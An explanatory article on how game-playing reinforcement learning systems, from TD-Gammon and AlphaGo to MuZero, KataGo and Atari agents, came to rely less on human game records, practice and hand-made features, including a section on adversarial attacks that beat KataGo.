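# How game-playing AI sheds human data and speed advantages after reaching a milestone

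## The four kinds of help a game-playing system can have

Computer programs that learn by trial and error have matched or beaten expert human players in backgammon, Go, StarCraft II and a growing list of other games. Critics objected that many of these programs had help: records of thousands of human games, more practice than fits into a lifetime, superhuman reactions, or training tailored to a single game. Later systems have often managed with less help. To judge how often, and what they used instead, readers need to know what the help consists of, which depends on how such systems learn.

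### How a system learns a game

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect more reward. The game is always in some state, such as a position on a board. The system picks an action, the game moves to a new state, and the system eventually receives a reward, such as a point or a win. Training improves the system's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

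In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) out of 304 matchboxes. Each box stood for one layout of the grid (a state), and the coloured beads inside stood for the squares where the machine could move (its actions). Michie shook the box that matched the current grid, and the bead that rolled to the front decided the move. If the machine won, he returned each bead it had played to its box and added three more of the same colour. After a draw he added one more, and after a loss he kept the beads that had been played. The mixture of beads was the machine's policy, and these changes made winning moves more likely and gradually eliminated losing ones. After about twenty games the machine was regularly drawing against Michie, who was playing perfectly.

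Matchboxes run out quickly. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, a paper on contests between people and game-playing programs, cite an estimate of roughly 10^170 possible states for Go. Modern systems therefore replace the boxes with a neural network, which can respond sensibly to positions it has never met. Many also learn a value for each position, meaning the reward they can expect from there. One common method nudges the value of a position towards the value of the position that follows it:

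V(S) ← V(S) + α[V(S′) − V(S)]

Here S is the earlier position, S′ is the later one, and α is a small step size. Suppose a system rates a position at 0.5, an even chance of winning, and its next move wins the game, which is worth 1. If α is 0.1, the earlier position's rating rises to 0.55. Over many games, credit for a win spreads back to the earlier moves that led to it.

A learner also needs an opponent or a teacher, and two backgammon programs that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM illustrate these options. For Neurogammon, which won a computer tournament in 1989, Tesauro played 400 games against himself and trained the networks to treat his moves as the best ones. This is behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to predict and copy the action a person took in each situation. Neurogammon reached the level of an intermediate player. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by self-play, which means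 playing against copies of itself, and one version played 1.5 million such games. Canaan and colleagues recount that this version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. It still used the descriptions of the board that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon.

Cloning and self-play each have a characteristic weakness. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, a 2019 blog post by the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan about DeepMind's StarCraft II system, explains how errors compound in cloning. A small mistake takes the copy into a situation that the human experts seldom visited, where it has fewer examples to learn from and so makes a larger mistake, and so on. If the expected loss per step is ε, the worst-case loss over a game of T steps grows as T²ε, so doubling the length of the game quadruples it. Data from many players of mixed ability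 can reduce the problem, because it includes recoveries from bad positions. In self-play, a system that plays only against its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies, as if it learned paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Developers counter this by keeping a varied population of opponents. They also often combine the two methods, using cloning to reach a decent standard and reinforcement learning after that.

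### What counts as help, and how to measure it

Human data means records of people playing that developers use to train a system, measured in games or positions. A system learns from scratch if it starts from random parameters and uses no such records. This definition excludes human knowledge that enters through the rules of the game, hand-made descriptions of the board, or reward shaping, which adds hand-designed rewards for intermediate progress. DeepMind (2020) listed human data, domain knowledge and known rules separately in a chart of its own board-game systems. The distinction matters for claims that a program learned from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whose criticism Canaan and colleagues summarise, objected that DeepMind's later Go programs still relied on knowledge their designers had supplied, and could learn neither the rules nor the method of searching ahead for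 themselves.

The usual measure of practice is sample efficiency, or how little play a system needs to reach a given level. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines it as 1/S, where S is the number of samples of play the system needs for a fixed score, so halving the play doubles the efficiency. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) instead divides the score by the number of frames, or screen updates, each of which usually lasts a sixtieth of a second. Dorner's measure is easier to interpret, since twice the score in a game need not mean twice the skill. By the *Review*'s figures, 200 million frames equal 38.5 days of continuous play, and 100 billion equal 52.7 years.

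Speed and precision need several measures. Actions per minute (APM) counts the commands a player issues; StarCraft II professionals exceed 300, according to Scientific American. Average APM can hide bursts, because a system may idle for most of a game and then act faster than any human could, which is why Irpan discussed a cap on bursts. APM also doesn't measure accuracy. Reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the first possible response to it, so a delay of 12 frames at the usual 60 frames per second is a fifth of a second. Privileged information, which is game data that a system receives directly and a person cannot see on the screen, can also make a system faster. For example, a program that reads the health of every unit at once saves the time a person would spend clicking on them one by one.

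Restriction to one game is the opposite of generality, which can be measured by the number of games a method can learn when developers train it afresh for each, or by the number a single trained system can play. The second measure is much more demanding. A method may master dozens of games while each trained system plays only one, and may fail even at that game if the board size changes. A system can also be restricted within a game, for example to one map or a short list of playable characters.

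### Less data, less play, less compute

Human data, play and compute (the amount of calculation) are separate resources, and a system can often use less of one by using more of another. Tesauro's second program did not use the 400 human games but played 1.5 million games of its own.

The exchange between play and compute follows a fairly regular curve, at least in the setting that Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, examined. Their systems store past experience and can learn from it repeatedly. The number of learning updates for each new step of play is the updates-to-data ratio, σ. The amount of play D needed to reach a given level then falls as σ rises:

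D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^a

The constants β and a come from fitting the curve to experiments, and D_min is the minimum play the system needs, however often it reuses that play. The total compute is roughly 10 · N · B · σ · D(σ), where N is the number of parameters in the network and B is the number of stored examples in each update. If raising σ from one update per step to four halves the play needed, the total number of updates still doubles, and so does the compute if N and B stay the same. Raising σ carelessly can also make a system worse, because it overfits to old experience. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that using more compute on a bigger network can also reduce the play needed.

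Rybkin and colleagues studied simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual body walk, so their curves do not carry over to Go or StarCraft. But the curves give a reason to doubt that a system that needs less practice also needs fewer resources overall.

Elapsed time is a poor guide to how much a system has played. DQN, a DeepMind system for Atari games, trained on 200 million frames in 9.5 days. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, trained on 20 billion in 12 hours, according to figures that Dorner collected. Fast simulators and many chips running at once let it play a hundred times as much in about a twentieth of the time. Higher scores can also mislead, because part of the gain may come from extra play. Dorner found that the best Atari scores rose about twice as fast when researchers set no limit on play as they did at a fixed 200 million frames, and attributed roughly half of the progress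 to extra play and the rest to better methods and more compute.

### Why no contest is completely fair

Critics usually complain that these kinds of help are unfair. Canaan and colleagues sorted the complaints into seven dimensions, which overlap with the four kinds of help but don't match them one for one.

| Dimension of fairness | What it compares | Related kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can perceive | Speed and precision |
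| Output | Available actions, their speed and their accuracy | Speed and precision |
| Experience | Time spent on this game and similar ones | Amount of practice |
| Knowledge | Material compiled by others, such as opening books or pre-trained networks | Human data |
| Compute | Calculating power, energy or cost | None directly |
| Psychological | Fatigue, fear and other passing states | None |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the world outside the game | None; usually favours people |

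The table has no row for a system's restriction to one game. Canaan and colleagues discuss this restriction but hold that it does not strictly affect the fairness of a match at a single game.

Canaan and colleagues argue that nobody could level all seven. Even when a program and a person both see only pixels, the program measures distances on the screen more exactly, while the person knows at a glance to collect coins and avoid fire. Emotions are harder still to equalise, since adding random errors to imitate stress would defeat the purpose of building a strong player. Equalising the tools leads to absurd results, because a human allowed to use everything the machine uses, including its search, ends up playing the machine's moves, and if the machine must give up whatever looks like mere calculation, nothing it does can count as mastery. They conclude that only an artificial system essentially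 equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human history, could offer a completely fair match.

The conclusion is a persuasive objection to treating a win at one game as proof of human-level intelligence, but a weaker objection to comparing two machines. Researchers can measure whether a newer program plays as well as an older one despite having slower reactions or having played fewer games, without deciding what a fair match with a person would be.

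### The claim that the help falls away

Irpan's post is a common starting point for the idea, under the heading "Once RL Does Okay, Making It Great Is Easier" (RL is reinforcement learning). Irpan observed that large projects tend either to fail completely or to become very good once they have enough compute, with few in between. Early on, the learning signal is too weak for the system to make progress. Once tuning strengthens it enough, further progress mostly takes more data and training time. Irpan's example was AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system. Its first win over a professional took almost three years of research, and its second took seven more days of training. Gwern similarly commented on AlphaStar's announcement that getting an approach to human level takes immense work, and that surpassing it takes much less.

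These remarks concern playing strength and do not imply that a system that has become great will then rely less on human games or fast actions. Irpan saw little reason to give up a head start from human data, except as a deliberate research challenge, and was less sure how well AlphaStar would do under tighter limits on its actions.

Canaan and colleagues come much closer. They write that once a system has reached an important benchmark, later work tends to reduce its dependence on human expertise, the amount of play it needs and its use of superfast reactions, and to make it easier to apply to similar problems. That covers all four kinds of help. However, they hedge this observation with both "usually" and "often" and give no count of cases. They also say that their examples are not a representative sample of what people have written about these milestones.

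Earlier accounts cover parts of this history, mostly from Go. Quanta Magazine (2018) described a trend of leaving out human knowledge, using DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as the example. DeepMind's 2020 chart shows its systems mastering more games with less prior knowledge, though DeepMind chose which of its successes to include. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (Modern Descartes, 2025), by an engineer who rebuilt AlphaGo Zero, offers an explanation. On this account, the DeepMind team first improved the network and the search by hand over several rounds. Human games helped while the team was still finding out what could break, and the system could start from random play without them only once the whole training loop was robust.

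Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" argues that, across AI, methods with massive compute and little built-in knowledge perform best in the end, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, wrote in 2025 that knowledge from human data was "rapidly approaching a limit" in fields such as mathematics and coding. Neither claim covers reaction speed, and the bitter lesson favours using more compute, so it gives no reason to expect systems to need less practice.

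The pattern has no canonical statement, but a testable version is that after a system reaches a milestone in a game with one of the four kinds of help, a later system reaches at least the same level in the same game, under comparable rules, with that help gone or clearly smaller. The systems' levels can be compared through a match between them, their results against similar human opponents, or their scores. Any increase in compute, amount of play or other help counts as part of the result, because replacing one kind of help with another is weaker evidence than reducing one without increasing the others.

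There is a risk of bias in the test. Teams choose which help to remove, and failed attempts seldom make headlines. DeepMind (2017) called superhuman play without human input a "long-standing ambition" of AI research, so removing human games was a goal in itself and attracted effort accordingly. A kind of help that nobody cared to remove may survive for that reason alone. Five verdicts keep such cases apart:

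- Removed: a later system reached the level without the help, or with clearly less of it.
- Never needed: the milestone system itself did not have the help.
- Kept: later systems still relied on it, or did worse in an ablation, an experiment that takes out one ingredient to measure its contribution.
- Brought back: developers dropped the help and a later system for the game used it again.
- Not tested: no published system or experiment shows whether the level is possible without it.

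A system always needs some practice, so "removed" for practice means that the system needs much less play to reach the same level. For speed and precision, it means that the system stays within the human range on whichever measure the developers restricted. A human-like reaction delay, for example, does not limit accuracy or what the system can see.

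## Go and chess: removing human games and then the rules

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, the first time a computer had beaten a professional at the full-sized game. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one, as RealKM's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* recounts. Over the next four years DeepMind built three successors, each with less help than the one before.

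| System | Human games | Hand-made board features | Tuning to one game | Rules of the game during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Almost none | Yes |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | Almost none | Only the legal moves in the current position |

### AlphaGo learned from human players first

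In 1997, a chess program beat the human world champion using rules for judging positions that experts had worked out by hand. Nobody managed to write good enough rules for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that Go programs therefore had to learn the game, at first from databases of games and eventually from self-play.

AlphaGo used both human games and the rules of Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two neural networks, a policy network that selects moves and a value network that evaluates positions. According to Nautilus' *Artificial intelligence learns to learn entirely on its own*, DeepMind first trained the program to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play against itself and learn from the results.

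Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the networks also received a small number of hand-made features, which described the board in more detail than the positions of the stones alone, and that the program used rollouts. These are fast, random games played from the current position to the end to estimate who is winning. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 176 GPUs (graphics chips), and the version that beat Lee ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks.

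### How search took the place of human moves

AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters and trained without human games, so DeepMind used the program's own search as the source of good moves to learn from. The network proposes moves, the search looks ahead and finds better ones, and training adjusts the network to propose those better moves.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes a board position and returns a list of probabilities, **p**, one for each possible move, and a value, v, between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). It looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the value of every move that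 led there.

At each step the search follows the move with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a paper about a later program called KataGo, gives the score of a move as:

V + 1.1 · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

V is the average value found so far after the move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it. The second part of the score is large for moves with a high P and a low N, and it shrinks as N grows.

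Suppose the network gives three possible moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 100 simulations, A has had 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, B has had 30 visits and an average of 0.30, and C has had 10 visits and an average of 0. The scores are about 0.21 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.10 for C, so the next simulation tries B. The network gave A the highest probability, but the search has found better results after B, so visits shift toward B.

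Now suppose that after 800 simulations the counts are 160 for A, 600 for B and 40 for C. Dividing by 800 gives the search probabilities, **π** = (0.20, 0.75, 0.05). The program picks its move according to these probabilities, continues the game in the same way for both sides, and scores the final position by the rules. The result, z, is +1 if the player to move in our example went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then changes the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this loss function:

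l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third discourages large parameters, which helps to prevent overfitting. If the network gives the position a value of 0.2 and the player wins, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is −(0.20 log 0.6 + 0.75 log 0.3 + 0.05 log 0.1), or about 1.12, so the first two terms add up to about 1.76. If an update moved the network's probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and its value to 0.3, that sum would fall to about 1.43.

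Behaviour cloning could use almost the same formula, with the human expert's move in place of **π**. But a collection of human games stays at one standard, whereas the search improves with the network. Search usually selects much stronger moves than the network does alone, so the network can improve by learning to match them. The next search then starts from better proposals and finds still better moves. The final scores keep the training accurate because they come from the rules of the game and don't depend on the network's own estimates.

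The loop could still miss good moves that the network gives a very low probability. To counter this, AlphaZero and KataGo mix random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current position. In KataGo, the noise has a weight of one quarter.

Tesauro's TD-Gammon had made a similar switch to self-play more than twenty years earlier, but it still used board features that Tesauro had designed by hand. AlphaGo Zero's network received as input only the current positions of the stones, their positions over the last few moves, and whose turn it was.

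### How much the human games had mattered

AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games against itself in three days, Discover reports. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's *Nature* paper of the same name, describes how the program's play developed. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and influence, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

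After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in their Seoul match, under the same time limits as that match. It used 4 TPUs to choose its moves, while its opponent used 48. These counts exclude the much larger amount of computation needed to generate millions of training games.

In its *Nature* paper, DeepMind also tested the effect of human data more directly by training a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human expert games. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day and ended up much stronger, even though the second network remained better at predicting professionals' moves.

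The second network learned only from human games, whereas AlphaGo had used them as a starting point for self-play. The comparison therefore does not show whether starting from human games would have helped or harmed AlphaGo Zero.

An intermediate version called Master offers some evidence on this point. Like every version before AlphaGo Zero, it started from human games, and it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Like AlphaGo Zero, it needed only 4 TPUs to play. DeepMind rated its programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The version that beat Lee was rated 3,739, Master roughly 4,800, and AlphaGo Zero 5,185 after 40 days and 29 million games of training. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11.

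Nearly three-quarters of the improvement from the Lee version to AlphaGo Zero therefore came while human games were still part of the training. This fits the Modern Descartes account, in which the human games became unnecessary only late in the project. In a commentary quoted by Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), Satinder Singh concluded more broadly that systems based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise. The results support this for Go, but the 100–0 score makes the gain from leaving out human games look larger than it was.

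### AlphaZero: the same method for chess, shogi and Go

AlphaGo Zero still relied on techniques specific to Go. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning, and DeepMind used this to turn each training position into eight. It also tuned the search settings for Go. Neither shortcut transfers to chess, where pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board.

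*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used the same network design for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The settings were also the same, except for the amount of exploration noise, which depended on the typical number of legal moves in each game. AlphaZero then played a strong program 100 times in each game, with one minute per move.

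| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

The short training times reflect the hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks.

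The human help removed in chess differed from that removed in Go. Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, judged positions by hand-made features such as pawn structure and king safety, rather than learning by copying grandmasters. It also relied on a library of openings and a table of solved endgames. AlphaZero had none of these. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on its network to pick out the ones worth examining. During self-play, it also found each of the 12 most popular human openings.

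Earlier chess programs had shown that self-play could work without human games. One called Meep began with random weights, trained by self-play, and beat international masters in 13 games out of 15. But Meep combined its weights with hand-made features and a traditional chess search. AlphaZero reached a much higher level without either.

The match conditions make the size of AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish hard to judge. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with 1 GB of memory for storing positions, while AlphaZero ran on 4 TPUs, and there is no agreed way to decide whether those resources are equal. The Go result is also limited, because the version of AlphaGo Zero that AlphaZero beat had trained for only three days. Silver and colleagues did not test AlphaZero against Master or the fully trained AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for far longer.

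*Learning to Play* calls it surprising that one architecture could play chess, shogi and Go, and credits AlphaZero as the first system to be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go. The method also used some built-in knowledge of each game. Silver and colleagues list the grid-shaped input, the encoding of special moves such as castling, a maximum game length and, above all, perfect knowledge of the rules.

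### MuZero: looking ahead without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to determine which position followed each move, which moves were legal, and whether an imagined game had ended and who had won. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced all these uses of the rules with predictions by a neural network.

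The learned model has three parts:

- A representation function, h, turns the recent board positions into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
- A dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- A prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

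To consider a move followed by a reply, MuZero applies h once to the real board, g once for the move and again for the reply, and then f to evaluate the outcome. It never needs to work out what the board would look like, and training does not require a hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of the quantities that the search uses: good moves, the eventual result and, in games that have them, rewards along the way.

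MuZero trains on its own games. Each training example starts from a position in one of these games and gives the model the next five moves that were played. After each move, the model predicts move probabilities, which should match the search's visit counts at that point in the game, and a value, which should match the final result. Because illegal moves never occur in the games, the network soon learns to give them very low probabilities. The search can continue past the end of an imagined game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

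MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with both programs using 800 simulations per move. Its Go network was also smaller, with 16 main building blocks to AlphaZero's 20. Although MuZero trained with searches that took about a tenth of a second, its learned model still matched AlphaZero's perfect simulator in Go when both had up to ten seconds.

Learning the rules did not obviously require much more training. MuZero trained on about 2 billion positions from its games, compared with 2.9 billion for AlphaZero, though each of MuZero's positions came with up to five further moves to learn from. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training. That is far fewer than AlphaZero's 5,000, but MuZero's chips were two generations newer, so the chip counts don't show how much compute it saved.

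MuZero was also not fully independent of the rules. During self-play, it still needed a conventional program to apply each chosen move, list the legal moves in the current position and decide who had won.

Some knowledge of the rules also entered through the design. AlphaZero's chess network took as input the last eight positions, along with counters for repeated positions and for moves without progress, which can lead to a draw. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero the last 100 positions instead, so that it could predict draws correctly. Their format for chess moves also had separate entries for the possible promotions of a pawn. MuZero removed the need for a perfect simulator while planning a move, which is valuable in settings where no such simulator exists. The same algorithm could also learn 57 Atari games, and later versions needed much less play.

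### KataGo: less compute, but still millions of games

All of these systems learned from far more games than a person could play. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 5,700 years to play the 21 million games that AlphaZero used for Go. Training also took a lot of compute. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years, the work of one TPU for 41 years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of the method, took about 74 GPU-years.

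Wu's KataGo overtook ELF's final version after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. This took about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of the compute ELF used. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both programs ran 1,600 simulations per move, and did slightly better when both had equal time. ELF had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, so KataGo reached a superhuman level with far less compute.

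KataGo also learned entirely from self-play, but it trained more efficiently. In AlphaZero's method, each game provides only one result for learning the value of positions, so it helps to play many games quickly. But learning which moves to propose requires deep searches, which are slow. KataGo therefore varied the depth of its search. At the start of training, it ran up to 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and up to 100 on the rest, and it recorded only the deeply searched turns for training. This averaged at most 225 simulations per turn, so KataGo could play well over twice as many games as it could have with a full search on every turn.

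Wu also trained the network to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end of the game. If a player lost because of a misjudged corner, the ownership of each point shows where the game went wrong, which the result alone does not. This kind of feedback is specific to Go, as are some features that Wu restored to the network's input, such as whether a player could capture a group by a forced sequence known as a ladder.

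To measure each technique's contribution, Wu removed them one at a time in shorter runs of about two days. Without the ownership and score predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Without the Go features and two minor rules about passing, it took 1.55 times as long. Removing any one of the four general techniques made training take between 1.25 and 1.6 times as long. The six factors multiply to about 9, and the two specific to Go account for a factor of 2.6. Wu attributes the rest of the fiftyfold saving partly to differences in engineering and partly to techniques whose benefits were still growing when the short runs ended.

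KataGo brought hand-made features back to Go to save compute, though superhuman play did not require them. Its training reduced the number of games much less than it reduced compute. KataGo played 4.2 million games, a fifth of AlphaZero's total but nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days.

KataGo's developers then used much of the saved compute to make the program stronger. By 2022 the latest KataGo networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 30 times as much as the original run. KataGo's methods may not save as much compute in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest practical model, but warns that the best way to divide compute between finishing games and searching positions may differ between Go and chess.

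One KataGo network can play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19 and under several rule sets, because Wu varied both during training. Most earlier reproductions of AlphaZero could play on only one board size.

### The Go programs that lose to bad players

Ratings and matches measure how well a program does against ordinary strong opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for the opponents against which KataGo would do worst. They trained an adversary that played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not see the network's parameters.

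When KataGo played without search, the first adversary could sometimes get it to pass too early and lose on points under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late.

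This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. It still won 72% when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Yet it lost to human amateurs. Its strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could learn it and beat the programs without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. For one of them, KataGo's developers had started a small share of its self-play games from positions that featured the ring attack. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 92% of games against it with a slight variation on the same strategy. Retraining the adversary took only 8% of the compute used for the defence.

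In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The defended program could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so this training had made attacks harder but still possible.

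For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that the new program played at the level of top human professionals when it searched deeply. An adversary still beat it in 78% of games, again by capturing a ring of its stones.

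Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, the researchers consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges, because nothing leads the copies to create them. Human opponents vary more, and amateurs easily learn to see the danger to the ring. However, the researchers did not train a comparison program on human games, so the experiments do not show that dropping those games caused the weakness or that restoring them would fix it.

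The weakness qualifies the claim that self-play programs reached the earlier level without human data. They did so in matches against strong opponents, but they were not reliable against every opponent that a human professional would beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, maintaining many different strategies, or seeking a strategy that no opponent can exploit. DeepMind had taken the last approach for the board game Stratego.

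## Atari: learning from less play

The Go programs stopped learning from human games but still played millions of games against themselves. On Atari, researchers started without human games and spent much of the following decade reducing how much play their programs needed to learn.

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, became a standard test because they vary widely and were designed to entertain people, not to suit a particular algorithm. Researchers run them in the Arcade Learning Environment, a simulator that gives a program the screen image and score and accepts up to 18 joystick actions. DeepMind's DQN, short for deep Q-network, learned seven of the games in 2013 and 49 in 2015. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes DQN as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large number of them.

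### DQN: 39 days of play for each game

DQN learns a value, written Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s, and not just one value per state. Training nudges the network's estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the value of the best action there. The discount factor, γ, is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If a move earns 1 point and the best next action has a value of 5, a γ of 0.99 gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95.

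The network's input was the game screen, in greyscale and shrunk to 84×84 pixels. A single frame can't show which way a ball is moving, and in Space Invaders the enemy's shots can disappear for several frames, so programs usually receive a stack of recent frames. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes how DQN stored its past moves in a replay buffer and trained on samples from it, with one update for every four moves. It also describes how DQN calculated its targets with an older, frozen copy of the network, which made learning more stable.

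DQN used no records of human play to learn the Atari games it mastered, but it needed a great deal of practice. It trained on 200 million frames per game, equal to 39 days of continuous play. Atari systems normally choose one action for every four frames, so this amounts to 50 million decisions. The professional game testers who set the human scores had practised each game for about two hours, according to Dorner, so DQN had more than 450 times as much practice as they did.

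Later research went in two directions. DeepMind built Agent57 (2020) and MEME (2022) to beat the human score in all 57 games of an enlarged set. EfficientZero (2021), BBF (2023) and others were designed to play well after only 100,000 decisions, on a set of 26 games.

| System | Frames per game | Continuous play | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 39 days | Many of 49 |
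| Agent57 | Up to 78 billion | 41 years | 57 of 57 |
| MEME | Up to 390 million | 75 days | 57 of 57 |
| BBF | 400,000 | 1.85 hours | 12 of 26 |

### What the human score measures

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

(system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 and the tester scored 12.1; in Alien, the figures are 227.8 and 7,127.7, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a different learning method, reports that the system DreamerV3 scored 82 in Boxing and 1,118 in Alien after 100,000 decisions. Those scores scale to 683% and 13%. Their average is 348%, even though DreamerV3 scored far below the tester in Alien.

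The mean over all games has the same problem. MuZero had a higher mean than Agent57 because of very high scores in games such as Beam Rider (27,469%), even though it did no better than random play in Venture. The median is not affected by such outliers, but a system can fail completely at almost half the games without lowering it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also reported a capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as 100%. On this measure, Agent57 scored 100% and MuZero 89.9%. Work on the 26-game set often uses the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is steadier than the mean or median, but it leaves out the worst failures.

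The human score is also a modest target in most games. Dorner cites a median normalised score of 4,400% for human world records. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some systems average more than 10,000% and still fall well short of the human records. In other games, the tester left little room for improvement. In Skiing, the tester scored −4,336.9, random play scores −17,098.1, and the best possible score is −3,272, so even perfect play would reach only about 108%. "Above human" on Atari therefore means better than a competent tester with two hours of practice, and how much skill that shows depends on the game.

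### Montezuma's Revenge, with and without human demonstrations

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, while the tester scored 4,753. The player explores a pyramid of rooms full of traps and collects keys to open its doors. To pass the first level, the player must visit at least 15 of its 24 rooms, and reaching the first key alone takes about 70 decisions (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*).

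DQN explores mostly by occasionally choosing a random action. If only one sequence of 70 actions led to the key, a player picking randomly among 18 actions would find it about once in 10^88 attempts. Many sequences work, so the real odds are far better, but still too low for a system that learns nothing until it scores. A human demonstration solves this by showing the system a route to the reward.

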